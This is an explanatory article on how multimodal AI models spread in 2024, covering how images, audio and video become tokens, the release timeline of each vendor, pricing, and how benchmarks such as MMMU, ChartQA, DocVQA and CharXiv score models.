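# The 2024 spread of multimodal AI models and its consequences for capability evaluation

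## What is a multimodal model, and what is a capability evaluation?

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. Most of the chatbots that became popular in late 2022 and 2023 ran on language models that took in text and produced text. Almost every significant vendor released a multimodal model during 2024, according to *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, a review by the software developer Willison (2024).

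A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The best-known tests for language models consisted of written questions with written answers. A model that accepts images or speech can succeed or fail in ways that written questions can't reveal, so multimodal models needed new tests.

### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. In Gemini models, a token is about four characters long, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A neural network, today almost always a transformer, then computes how each position in the sequence affects the others. For such a network to process an image, engineers have to turn the image into a sequence of vectors too.

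Using one vector per pixel costs too much. A transformer compares every position with every other, so the work grows with the square of the sequence's length. A small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 pixels, which makes about 2.5 billion pairs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches instead and treated each patch as if it were a word. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, the number of patches is

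N = HW / P²

With 16-pixel patches, the same small image becomes a sequence of 196 patches, which form about 38,000 pairs. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has three color values. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of the right length, then adds a second vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training, these place markers carry no information about rows and columns, so the network has to learn from examples which patches are adjacent. With up to 300 million training images, the method matched or beat the best image classifiers of its time.

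Raschka's *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* describes two common ways to connect such an image encoder to a language model. In one, a small additional layer (the projector) converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same size as the text vectors, and the language model receives image and text as a single sequence. In the other, the image vectors enter separately, through extra layers inside the language model. Meta built its Llama 3.2 vision models the second way and left the language model's parameters unchanged, which preserved its skill with text. When Nvidia built both versions for comparison, the single-sequence version read text in images more accurately, while the version with extra layers needed less computation to handle high-resolution images.

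Vendors still count images in patches. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for its Claude models, counts one token per block of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Each model has a maximum image size, and the software normally shrinks anything larger before the model receives it. On Claude models with the lower limit, a scan of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to 1456 by 819, which reduces a letter 20 pixels high to less than 8. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible. Its newer models accept larger images, so the same letter would be about 13 pixels high.

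Small print was a known weakness from the beginning. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the tests and limits of GPT-4 with vision, recorded that the model could miss characters and mathematical symbols, and that it sometimes merged two nearby labels in a diagram into one meaningless term.

Sound goes through a similar process, with short slices of time in place of patches. Gemini models represent each second of audio as 32 tokens, according to Google's *Audio understanding*, so one token covers about 31 milliseconds and one minute takes 1,920 tokens. The models can also use sounds other than speech, such as birdsong or sirens. Some information is lost because Google's software lowers the quality of the recording and merges all channels into one before the model receives it. If a call center records the customer on one channel and the agent on the other, the model gets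 both voices on a single track, without the separation that would have helped with overlapping speech.

The model receives video as a series of still images taken at intervals. By default Google takes one frame per second, whatever the frame rate of the original, and a minute of video comes to 15,780 tokens, about eight times as many as a minute of audio. A tennis ball can cross the court in half a second, entirely between two frames. An earlier version of Google's documentation, which Anand quotes, warned that this rate might lose details of fast action and suggested slowing such clips down. One frame per second is still the default, but several Gemini models of 2026 have a second mode in which the model selects which parts of the video to load and at what frame rate. Google reports that this mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens and gives roughly 7% better results on long videos.

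### Native models and cascades

Instead of turning sound into tokens, developers can build a voice product as a cascade, a chain of separate systems that each pass their output to the next. ChatGPT's first voice mode was a cascade. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), the speech recognition system Whisper transcribed the user's words, and a text-to-speech model turned the reply into audio. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the reply from the transcript alone, so Willison called the impression of talking to the model "mostly an illusion."

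A transcript keeps the words and drops nearly everything else. If a user says "I'm fine" through tears, the language model receives the same text as it would from a cheerful user. When two people talk at once, a plain transcript doesn't show who said what. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) acknowledged that in this arrangement GPT-4 could not directly observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise, and could not laugh, sing or express emotion in its replies. The chain was also slow because each system had to wait for the one before it. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

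GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, replaced the chain of separate models with one network trained on text, images and audio together. It responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, close to the pace of human conversation. Such a model is natively multimodal, meaning that one network processes the modalities directly, without a separate transcription or captioning step. If a captioning system first reduces a photograph to "a man standing beside a car", a language model that receives only the caption cannot answer a question about the license plate.

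A multimodal model can be called "native" even if it does not work on the raw recording. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, used the term because Google had trained them jointly on text, images, audio and video. Their audio input consisted of features that another Google system, the Universal Speech Model, had computed from the sound. Such features preserve nuances that a transcript would lose, but they still omit some of the information in the original.

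A drawback of the native design is that it produces no intermediate transcript. In a cascade, a developer can read the transcript to find out whether the recognizer misheard the question or the language model answered it badly. OpenAI still offers cascades to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages. Testers of native models also have trouble tracing errors. For its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI converted existing written tests into speech with a synthetic voice and, in most cases, scored only the words of the spoken answer. OpenAI acknowledged that a mistake could come either from GPT-4o or from a synthetic voice that had rendered the question badly. The synthetic clips might also fail to represent real conditions such as background noise or people talking over each other.

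By 2026 the two designs had partly converged. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes GPT-Live, OpenAI's third-generation voice system. Its voice model is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. When a question needs deeper reasoning or a web search, the voice model passes the work to a separate, more capable model while keeping the conversation going. One network handles the speech from end to end, but a wrong answer may again come from either of two models.

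### How a benchmark produces a score

Buyers use capability evaluations to choose between products, researchers use them to measure progress, and governments use them to judge whether a new model poses a risk. Companies that build software on top of models write tests for their own purposes, and Willison argues that a good set of these tests lets a company adopt new models faster than its competitors.

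Developers also use evaluations to decide whether to release a model. In 2024 OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four categories of risk, including cybersecurity and persuasion, and deployed only those that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. GPT-4o was rated medium overall because of its persuasion score. Under the same rules, OpenAI would stop developing a model that was still rated critical after safeguards were added.

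Most comparisons between models rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. The simplest rule is to score a model by the fraction of items it answers correctly. If the answers are free text, a person or another model has to grade them. Multiple-choice items don't require such judgment, which is one reason they are so common.

Multiple choice also rewards guessing. Suppose that a benchmark has 200 items with four options each and that a model answers 140 of them correctly, a score of 70%. A program that picks options at random would get about 50 right, or 25%, and this is the chance level. The usual correction for guessing is

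corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which here gives (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. The reasoning is simple. If the model can really answer 120 of the items and guesses on the other 80, luck will give it about 20 of those 80, for a total of 140. The formula removes the lucky 20 and recovers 120 out of 200, or 60%.

The correction lowers weak models' scores the most. Raw scores of 30% and 40% look fairly close, but they become about 7% and 20%. The correction also helps compare benchmarks with different numbers of answer options. OpenAI used five options in its accuracy tests of GPT-4 with vision, for a chance level of 20%, so a raw score of 60% there becomes 50% after correction. With four options, the same raw score becomes about 47%.

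The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which is often untrue. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every item and guesses between the rest will score about 50%. The formula corrects this to 33%, although the model could not fully answer a single item. Scores from guessing also vary from one run to the next. On 200 four-option items, a pure guesser will usually score between 19% and 31%, so a score of 29% does not show ability. The chance level also does not account for items whose wording gives the answer away, so researchers measure a text-only baseline, which is the model's score without the image, audio or video.

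Benchmarks also become less useful when they saturate, meaning that most models answer nearly all items correctly and the score no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU, a widely used written exam in 57 subjects, was approaching saturation by the end of 2023. Google reported a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, compared with a previous best of 86.4% and an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

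Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It raises the score without raising the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Even brief exposure to related material can raise a score, as Google found with HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the best ending for a passage. Google trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred additional steps on web pages that matched the benchmark's training portion, which is separate from the items used for scoring. The model's accuracy on the scored items rose to 96.0%, above the 92.3% that Google measured for GPT-4. Google concluded that results on the benchmark depend on what the training data contains. It also withheld its results on another benchmark, LAMBADA, after a search for leaked data found problems.

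### The situation at the end of 2023

By the end of 2023, only two general models that accepted images stood out. GPT-4 with vision reached paying ChatGPT users that autumn and outside developers in November, and Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December. Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 62.4% on MMMU, a new benchmark of college-level questions about images. This was more than five points above the previous best, and scores were still low enough for the test to distinguish between models. Gemini 1.0 could also take in audio and video, while ChatGPT's voice conversations still relied on transcribing speech to text.

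## Which vendors released models that see, hear or watch in 2024?

At least nine companies released or previewed a model with image input during 2024: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and Amazon. Fewer added audio and video. Some abilities reached customers months after the vendor first showed them, which makes release dates from that year ambiguous. For example, Willison gives two defensible dates for Gemini 1.5 Pro in his review: February, when Google announced it, and April, when Google opened it to developers generally.

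An announcement usually comes with a demonstration and benchmark scores. Public access begins when ordinary users can use the model in an app such as ChatGPT, and developer access begins when programmers can call it through an API (application programming interface). Outside testers mostly use the API because entering thousands of benchmark items into an app by hand is impractical. They can also test open-weight models, whose vendors have published their weights (the learned numbers that make up the network). Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, while a closed model runs only on the servers of the vendor and its partners.

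| Vendor | Model | Announced | Usable | Inputs | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb. 15 | Selected developers Feb. 15; public preview Apr. 9 | Text, images, video; audio from April | Text | Closed |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Mar. 4 | Mar. 4, app and API (smallest model later) | Text, images | Text | Closed |
| xAI | Grok-1.5V, then Grok-2 | April | October, on X | Text, images | Text | Closed |
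| OpenAI | GPT-4o, text and images | May 13 | May 13, app and API | Text, images | Text | Closed |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, voice in ChatGPT | May 13 | Small test group late July; all Plus and Team users from Sept. 24 | Speech | Speech | Closed |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, audio in the API | May 13 | Oct. 1 (live); Oct. 17 (single requests) | Text, audio | Text, audio | Closed |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, live camera | May 13 | Dec. 12, mobile apps | Speech, images, live video | Speech | Closed |
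| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 14 | May 14, API preview | Text, images, audio, video | Text | Closed |
| Microsoft | Phi-3-vision | May | May | Text, images | Text | Open |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20 | June 20, app and API | Text, images | Text | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen2-Audio | July | August | Text, audio | Text | Open |
| Alibaba | Qwen2-VL | August | August (smaller versions); September (largest) | Text, images, video | Text | Open |
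| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | September | September | Text, images | Text | Open |
| Meta | Llama 3.2 11B and 90B | September | September, with limits in the EU | Text, images | Text | Open |
| Amazon | Nova Lite and Nova Pro | December | December | Text, images, video | Text | Closed |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Dec. 11 | Dec. 11, experimental version | Text, images, audio, video | Text; speech and images for selected partners | Closed |

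### From February to June

Developers could sign up for a private preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro on the day of its announcement, according to Google (2024). Its main novelty was a larger context window (the amount of material, measured in tokens, that a model can process at once), which held up to one million tokens, against 32,000 for Gemini 1.0. According to Pichai and Hassabis in *Our next-generation model*, that is enough for one hour of video or 11 hours of audio. In one of Google's examples, the model used a simple line drawing to find the matching scene in a 44-minute Buster Keaton film.

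The Keaton film was silent, and developers did not get audio input until the public preview of April 9. In AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out its models, Gemini 1.5 Pro could then use both the frames and the soundtrack of an uploaded video. Konzelmann and Li (2024) promised the same for the API "soon". In April, a tester could therefore have given the model the same film through both routes and found that it used the dialogue only in AI Studio. By mid-May, both Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller, faster Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted mixtures of text, images, audio and video, as Velloso and Woodward reported in *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models* (2024).

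The April preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a free tier limited to 50 requests a day and two per minute, according to Willison's *Gemini 1.5 Pro public preview* (2024), which also lists the paid prices. At one request per item, a 1,000-item benchmark would have taken 20 days on the free tier.

Anthropic added image input to all three sizes of Claude 3. Verdict (2024) reported that the two larger models, Opus and Sonnet, were available in the app and the API right away. The smallest and cheapest, Haiku, followed. Users could upload images such as tables, graphs and photos, up to 8,000 by 8,000 pixels, and Claude answered in text. Anthropic's report on the models, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), advises against using small or low-resolution images.

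Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June on the web, in its iPhone app and through its API, and free users had access too. Anthropic called it its strongest vision model yet, citing standard vision benchmarks and its ability to transcribe text from imperfect images. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) is dated June 21, but Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the release date as June 20, the day Willison wrote about it. Anthropic said it was developing "new modalities" but did not name them, and the Claude models of 2024 continued to take images and text and return text.

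That spring, two other vendors introduced models with image input. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, previewed Grok-1.5V in April, but users of its chatbot on the social network X did not get image input until October, by which time the company had moved on to Grok-2. In May, Microsoft published the weights of Phi-3-vision, a small model for text and images. For speech, Microsoft relied on its partner OpenAI, whose GPT-4o audio model it offered to Azure cloud customers as a public preview later in the year.

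### GPT-4o, from demonstration to product

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13 as a model that accepts any mixture of text, audio, images and video and produces any mixture of text, audio and images. The version released that day accepted only text and images and produced only text. OpenAI began rolling it out to free and paying ChatGPT users and offered it to developers through the API. OpenAI said some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan, would receive an early test version of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks", and a small group of trusted partners would try audio and video in the API.

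ChatGPT kept its older voice mode, the cascade, while OpenAI prepared the new one. Willison recalls much confusion among users, some of whom thought they already had the new features. Anyone who used the app in those weeks to judge how well GPT-4o handled audio was judging replies to Whisper transcripts.

In late June OpenAI postponed the Voice Mode rollout by a month. Reuters' *OpenAI delays rolling out its 'Voice Mode' to July* (2024) cites technical issues and the company's wish to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content. OpenAI also had to prepare its servers to handle millions of users in real time, according to the statement that VentureBeat published. The company planned to release video and screen sharing, which it had also demonstrated in May, separately and gave no date.

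A small number of Plus subscribers got the new voice mode, now called Advanced Voice Mode, at the end of July. In the May demonstration, the assistant had sung, read stories dramatically and calmed a nervous speaker (Axios, 2024). For the test version, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing and added filters that blocked any output containing music. OpenAI described these measures in its August system card as protection against generating copyrighted content. A tester who asked for a song in August and was refused saw the effect of OpenAI's instructions and could not tell whether the model was able to sing. OpenAI also left out one of the voices from the May demonstration after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it resembled her own, though the company denied having based it on hers.

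OpenAI began the wider release of Advanced Voice on September 24, with five new voices, and planned to reach all ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers within a week, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls out its Advanced Voice feature to ChatGPT Plus and Team* (2024). It began adding the feature to the web version of ChatGPT on November 19, again for paying customers.

OpenAI gave developers two forms of audio access in October 2024. The Realtime API, opened as a public beta on October 1, keeps a connection open and streams sound in both directions, so a user can interrupt the model in mid-sentence. It supported only voice at launch, and *Introducing the Realtime API* (OpenAI, 2024) lists vision and video as later additions. From October 17, developers could also send a recording as a single request and choose text, audio or both as the reply. This is too slow for natural conversation but suits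 benchmarks better, since most consist of separate recorded clips with one answer each. The Realtime API remained in beta until August 2025, when OpenAI declared it ready for production use and released a new speech model.

Live video came last. On December 11 Google released a preview of camera and screen sharing in voice conversations. OpenAI began adding the same feature to its mobile apps the next day, with a daily limit on use. OpenAI expected the rollout to take a week, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

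Paying users got general access to the new voice mode 19 weeks after the May announcement, the audio API took 20 weeks, and live video took 30. GPT-4o's own image output took even longer. ChatGPT kept using a separate model, DALL·E, to produce pictures for the rest of 2024, and OpenAI's release notes did not record images from "4o Image Generation" until spring 2025. Independent testers therefore had to check the claims of May 13 in stages over almost a year. The model also changed during that time, so tests of its image input in May and of its audio in October may have used different versions.

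### Open weights in autumn, Amazon and Google in December

Several companies released models that researchers could download. Alibaba released the smaller versions of Qwen2-VL at the end of August and the largest in September. Mistral, a French company, followed with Pixtral 12B, and Meta released two Llama 3.2 models with 11 and 90 billion parameters. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, added the small SmolVLM in November. On December 24 Alibaba released QvQ, which works through a problem about an image in written steps before it answers. Willison ran it on his laptop.

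Downloadable models spared testers some of the problems they had with GPT-4o, because a laboratory can keep a copy of the weights and repeat an experiment years later, with no usage limit and no risk that the vendor will alter or withdraw the model. This advantage applied mostly to tests with images. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL also accepted video, but without the soundtrack, and Alibaba had a separate model, Qwen2-Audio, for recordings. To ask Alibaba's open models about a film with its sound, a researcher had to run both and combine the results.

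Amazon released the Nova family in December. Nova Lite and Nova Pro accepted text, images and video, and separate Nova models generated images and short videos. Amazon also announced plans to release a voice mode in the first quarter of 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on December 11. All developers could send it text, images, audio and video and receive text. Only early-access partners could use its new speech and image generation, according to Pichai in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*. The same day, Google released a Multimodal Live API that let developers stream audio and video to the model from a camera or screen and let users interrupt the model. Basu Mallick and Korevec, in *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* (2024), expected speech and image generation to become more widely available in 2025 and promised invisible watermarks in all generated images and audio.

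### How far each modality spread

All nine vendors had a model that accepted images by the end of 2024, but only Google, OpenAI and Alibaba had one that accepted audio. Of the nine, only Google and Alibaba offered video input until December, when Amazon and OpenAI added it. OpenAI's version worked only in the ChatGPT app, with a live camera or a shared screen.

By the final count, one more vendor offered video input than audio input. Video reaches a model as still images, so a vendor that already has image input has most of what silent video requires. Sound needs its own encoder and different training data, so a model advertised as accepting video might not have been able to follow a conversation on the screen.

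Only OpenAI and Google offered models that produced speech themselves, and Google's became available only in December. Many other products could talk, because any developer can attach a text-to-speech system to a language model. Listeners can't tell from a natural voice whether the model that wrote the words also produced the sound. One of the most discussed examples was Google's NotebookLM, which used two synthetic podcast hosts to turn a user's documents into a conversation.

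By the autumn of 2024, testers could compare image input across every large vendor, but only one vendor offered live spoken conversation through an API in October, and two did in December.

### Prices, context windows and borrowed language models

At the end of 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o cost $5 in June 2024, according to Willison's post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), and $2.50 by December. Among smaller models, GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B cost less than 4 cents.

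To show what this meant for images, Willison worked out the price of a short description for each of the 68,000 photos in his personal library, using Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. Each photo takes 260 input tokens, and a description takes about 100 output tokens:

input: 68,000 × 260 = 17.68 million tokens, at $0.0375 per million = $0.66

output: 68,000 × 100 = 6.8 million tokens, at $0.15 per million = $1.02

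Describing all 68,000 pictures would cost $1.68, more than half of it for the written output. The same number of input tokens would have cost about $177 at GPT-4 Turbo's December 2023 price, though this comparison is approximate because vendors convert images to tokens differently. Willison tried the model on a photo of two butterflies at a feeder and got a detailed description for a small fraction of a cent. He did not measure how many of the 68,000 descriptions would have been right.

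He attributes the fall in prices to competition and greater efficiency. By his count, 18 organizations had a model that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, at the end of 2024. A year earlier, no rival had produced a better model. Efficiency improved in models such as Gemini 1.5, which Google built as a mixture of experts, a network divided into smaller parts that run only when relevant to the input. With this design, Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the quality of the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra while using less computing power.

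Audio did not become cheap in the same way. OpenAI's first price for audio input in the Realtime API was $100 per million tokens, 20 times its price for text, and audio output cost $200. By its own conversion, this came to about 6 cents per minute of listening and 24 cents per minute of speaking. A one-hour conversation in which the user and the model each speak for half the time would have cost

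30 × $0.06 + 30 × $0.24 = $9.00

or more than five times the price of Willison's whole photo library. The real bill would have been higher, because the model also has to process earlier turns again as the conversation continues. OpenAI introduced a discount for such repeated audio at the end of October. Google's audio input was cheaper, at least for recordings. At the April price of $7 per million tokens and with room for 9.5 hours in a prompt, an hour of sound cost roughly 75 cents, against $3.60 at OpenAI, although OpenAI's price was for live conversation.

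Video input depended more on the size of the context window than on price. If one million tokens hold an hour of video, each second takes about 278 tokens. Most 2023 models accepted 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, enough for about 15 or 30 seconds at that rate. Gemini 1.0's window of 32,000 tokens would hold just under two minutes, and the 128,000-token window that was standard for Gemini 1.5 Pro at its announcement would hold less than eight. Long speech recordings also needed a large window. A lecture that Google used as an example in April came to more than 117,000 tokens. By the end of 2024, according to Willison, every serious provider had a model with a window of at least 100,000 tokens, and Google offered up to two million.

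Image input was also easier to add than spoken conversation, because vendors could attach an image encoder to an existing language model, as Meta did with Llama 3.2. Google did something similar with its open Gemma models, which handled only text when they launched in February. In May it added PaliGemma, which could caption images and answer questions about them. For GPT-4o's voice, however, OpenAI trained a new network. This probably explains much of why image input spread more widely than speech, since Mistral or Microsoft could add an image encoder at modest cost, while only the richest companies tried to train a new network for voice. Safety concerns may also have slowed speech, as OpenAI's reasons for its delay suggest.

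### Access by country

Many of these models were not available everywhere, and Europeans often had to wait. Google opened the preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro to more than 180 countries in April, but Willison could not find the United Kingdom or any of Europe on the list. In May Google put the number at more than 200 countries and territories. Anthropic launched Claude 3 in 159 countries.

In September, OpenAI extended Advanced Voice Mode to all subscribers on its paid Plus and Team plans, except those in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, as Fla noted in *ChatGPT App expands voice features for Plus and Team Users*. When OpenAI released live video in December, it excluded the same places but no longer the United Kingdom.

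Meta's license for Llama 3.2 withheld the rights to the multimodal models from individuals living in the European Union and companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on them. The text-only models had no such restriction. Meta had earlier cited the unpredictability of European regulation as its reason. A scientist living in Paris could still download the open weights, but had no license to run the image tests that a colleague in Boston could run.

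### Inputs and outputs in late 2026

Google's current Gemini models accept text, images, audio and video. The company first gave speech and image output to a group of partners and has since opened it to other developers. Anthropic's Claude models accept text and images and reply in text.

OpenAI covers the most modalities in a single app, but it no longer does so with one model. In ChatGPT, GPT-6 answers with a mix of text, visuals and interactive elements such as calculators. A separate product, ChatGPT Images, generates pictures and can use a selfie to show how a piece of clothing would look on the user. Spoken conversation runs on GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI introduced on October 15, 2026, along with a smaller version and new voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish.

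Anyone who tests "ChatGPT" on sound therefore needs to note which model handled it. How the sound reaches the model matters as much as it did in 2024. Developers have been able to send recordings to GPT-4o since October 2024, but OpenAI did not announce audio file uploads in ChatGPT until October 6, 2026. These uploads require a paid plan and still vary in availability by region, app version and model.

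## What can be tested once a model accepts images and screens?

A model that accepts images can take exams with figures, read charts and scanned forms, solve mathematics problems from a diagram, and operate a computer by looking at its screen. Researchers had published tests for several of these abilities by the end of 2023, and many more models that could take them came out in 2024. Six tests cover most of these abilities.

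| Benchmark | Size | Form of the answer | Human score | A leading score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 11,550 exam questions | 94% multiple choice | 76–89% | 78% (o1) |
| ChartQA | 32,700 questions | Word or number | — | 91% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| DocVQA | 50,000 questions | Text copied from the page | 94% | 95% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| CharXiv | 2,323 charts, five questions each | Short text or number | 80.5% (reasoning) | 47% (GPT-4o, reasoning) |
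| MathVista | 6,141 problems | Multiple choice or short answer | 60% | 68% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| OSWorld | 369 computer tasks | Mouse and keyboard actions | 72% | 22% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The percentages in different rows do not measure the same thing, because each test has its own scoring rule.

### Finding the facts before using them

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) includes a question that shows G and the next E flat above it on a staff and asks for the interval between them. The options are perfect 6th, compound perfect 4th, major 6th and minor 6th. If the question named the notes in text, answering it would take only the rule and a correct count. Because the notes appear in an image, the model must first identify them.

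A model can misread the notes, as GPT-4 with vision did when it read G and E flat as F and D and answered "major 6th". That answer was correct for F and D, which are nine semitones apart. A second model might read the notes correctly but lack the musical term for the interval. GPT-4 with vision also had a gap in terminology, since it denied that a compound perfect 4th (an octave plus a fourth) exists. A third model might read the notes and have the correct definitions, eight semitones for a minor sixth and nine for a major sixth, but miscount.

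The benchmark records only the chosen letter, so these failures in perception, knowledge and reasoning can look identical in the score. A model can also choose the correct letter after misreading the image. If it reads both notes one step too high, as A and F, it still gets "minor 6th" and full credit. Asking the question again with the notes written out can help separate the causes. A model that succeeds on the written version but fails on the image probably has a problem with perception.

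Yue and colleagues asked experts to identify the causes of 150 randomly chosen errors by GPT-4 with vision. The experts attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning, with the rest due to less common causes such as refusals and misunderstood wording. With a sample of 150, the 35% figure has a margin of error of about eight points in either direction, and the difference between knowledge and reasoning could easily be due to chance.

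The categories also depend on judgment. In a diagram of an automaton, a simple abstract machine, GPT-4 with vision detected the double circles but failed to identify them as the mark of an "accept state". The experts counted this as missing knowledge, though a computer scientist might call it a failure to see an accept state. Another question was about the defenses of a castle in a picture, and its text listed moats among the usual ones. The model chose an answer with a moat, although the picture didn't show whether the castle had one. In such cases the model may have taken from the question's text what it should have looked for in the image.

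### Exam questions with figures

The questions in MMMU come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, and the images include photographs, medical scans, sheet music and chemical structures. About 50 students collected the questions and, to limit contamination, looked for ones whose answers were printed elsewhere, for example at the back of the book.

A program searches the model's reply for the chosen option or a short answer, and the score is the fraction of answers that are correct. If the program finds no valid option in a reply to a multiple-choice question, it picks one at random. A model that refuses every such question would therefore score about chance level on them rather than zero.

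The human scores, which ranged from 76.2% to 88.6%, come from 90 college seniors, three per subject, who could consult their textbooks but not the internet. GPT-4 with vision scored 56.8% on the same 900 questions, and GPT-4o scored 69.1% in May 2024. Later that year, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored about 78%, just inside the human range. The models' scores may partly reflect abilities other than sight, since models can answer some image questions without the image, and models with high scores can still fail elementary tests of perception.

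### Charts, scanned pages and diagrams

*ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) combines 9,600 questions written by people with 23,100 that a program generated from chart summaries. *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Chart Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) quotes several of these questions about a chart of death rates by age group. One asks for a single rate and another for the group with the lowest rate. A harder one asks for the difference between the rates for "Under-5" and "70+ years old", so the model has to find and read two values, then subtract.

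The usual scoring rule accepts a number within 5% of the correct one and requires an exact match for words. If the two rates were 212 and 40, the difference would be 172, and the rule would accept anything from 163.4 to 180.6. A model that misread 212 as 220 would answer 180 and get full credit. This tolerance is reasonable when a chart has no printed values and people have to estimate too. But if applied literally to a question about a year, the rule would accept 1990 in place of 2020.

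By mid-2024 the best models had little room left to improve on ChartQA, but Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) doubted that they understood charts as well as their scores suggested. ChartQA's charts look much alike and come from only four sources, which *ChartLens* (2025) lists as Statista, Pew Research, Our World in Data and the OECD. Several open-weight models had also trained on similar charts and questions. Wang and colleagues took 174 questions from ChartQA and two older chart benchmarks, kept the charts and wrote new questions about them. One open model, SPHINX V2, fell from 63.2% accuracy to less than 29%, while the closed models they tested stayed close to their original scores.

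CharXiv is a benchmark of 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Each chart comes with four descriptive questions, such as what an axis label says, and one reasoning question that requires combining information from different parts of the chart. One of the descriptive questions has no answer in the chart, so a model that always names something will get it wrong. Because Greek letters and formulas can be typed in several ways, GPT-4o compares each short answer with a reference and grades it as right or wrong.

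This design partly separates reading from reasoning. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions correctly, compared with 92.1% for people, and 47.1% of the reasoning questions, compared with 80.5% for people. The gap was about 8 points on the descriptive questions and 33 on the reasoning questions. Most of the difficulty seems to have come after the model had read the labels, though some descriptive questions also involve counting. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a successor to ChartQA, adds dashboards and infographics, along with hypothetical questions and claims to check against the chart.

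For scanned pages, the standard test was DocVQA. Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020), in *DocVQA*, wrote 50,000 questions about printed, typed and handwritten documents, which come from an archive of industry records according to *Deep Learning based Visually Rich Document Content Understanding* (2024). The answer is a piece of text on the page, such as a date or an invoice number. Scoring gives partial credit for near misses:

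score = 1 − (characters to change / length of the longer answer)

A wrong answer earns partial credit if at least half of its characters match, and zero otherwise. If a scanned invoice has the number 10482 and a model answers 10432, the model earns 0.8 because only one of the five characters is wrong, although anyone who used the number would look up the wrong invoice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 95% includes partial credit, while the human figure of 94.36% counts only exact answers, so the comparison does not show that the model read documents better than people.

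*MathVista* (2023) combines mathematics problems from 28 existing datasets with three new ones, on puzzle figures, plots of functions and figures from scientific papers. A question about a plot can show a curve without its equation and ask whether the slope is greater at one point than at another. The model has to judge the slope from the drawing, whereas a written version would give the equation and the model could solve it by algebra. The score is the fraction of correct answers. During 2024, the best models passed the human average of about 60%, but that average came from people recruited online, so it is a poor guide to how mathematicians would score.

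OpenAI's o3 scored about 83% on MMMU, 87% on MathVista and 79% on CharXiv's reasoning questions in April 2025. After that, these tests were less useful for telling the best models apart. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models from all vendors, now keeps MMMU-Pro, a harder revision of MMMU, outside its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The index includes GDP.pdf, a test on dense professional documents.

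### Operating a computer from screenshots

A model that can read a screen can also act on it. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) tests models in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that testers can reset after each attempt) with a web browser, office programs, an email client and other ordinary software. The model receives an instruction and a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click 300 pixels across and 540 down. The software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. In the original experiments, models had at most 15 steps.

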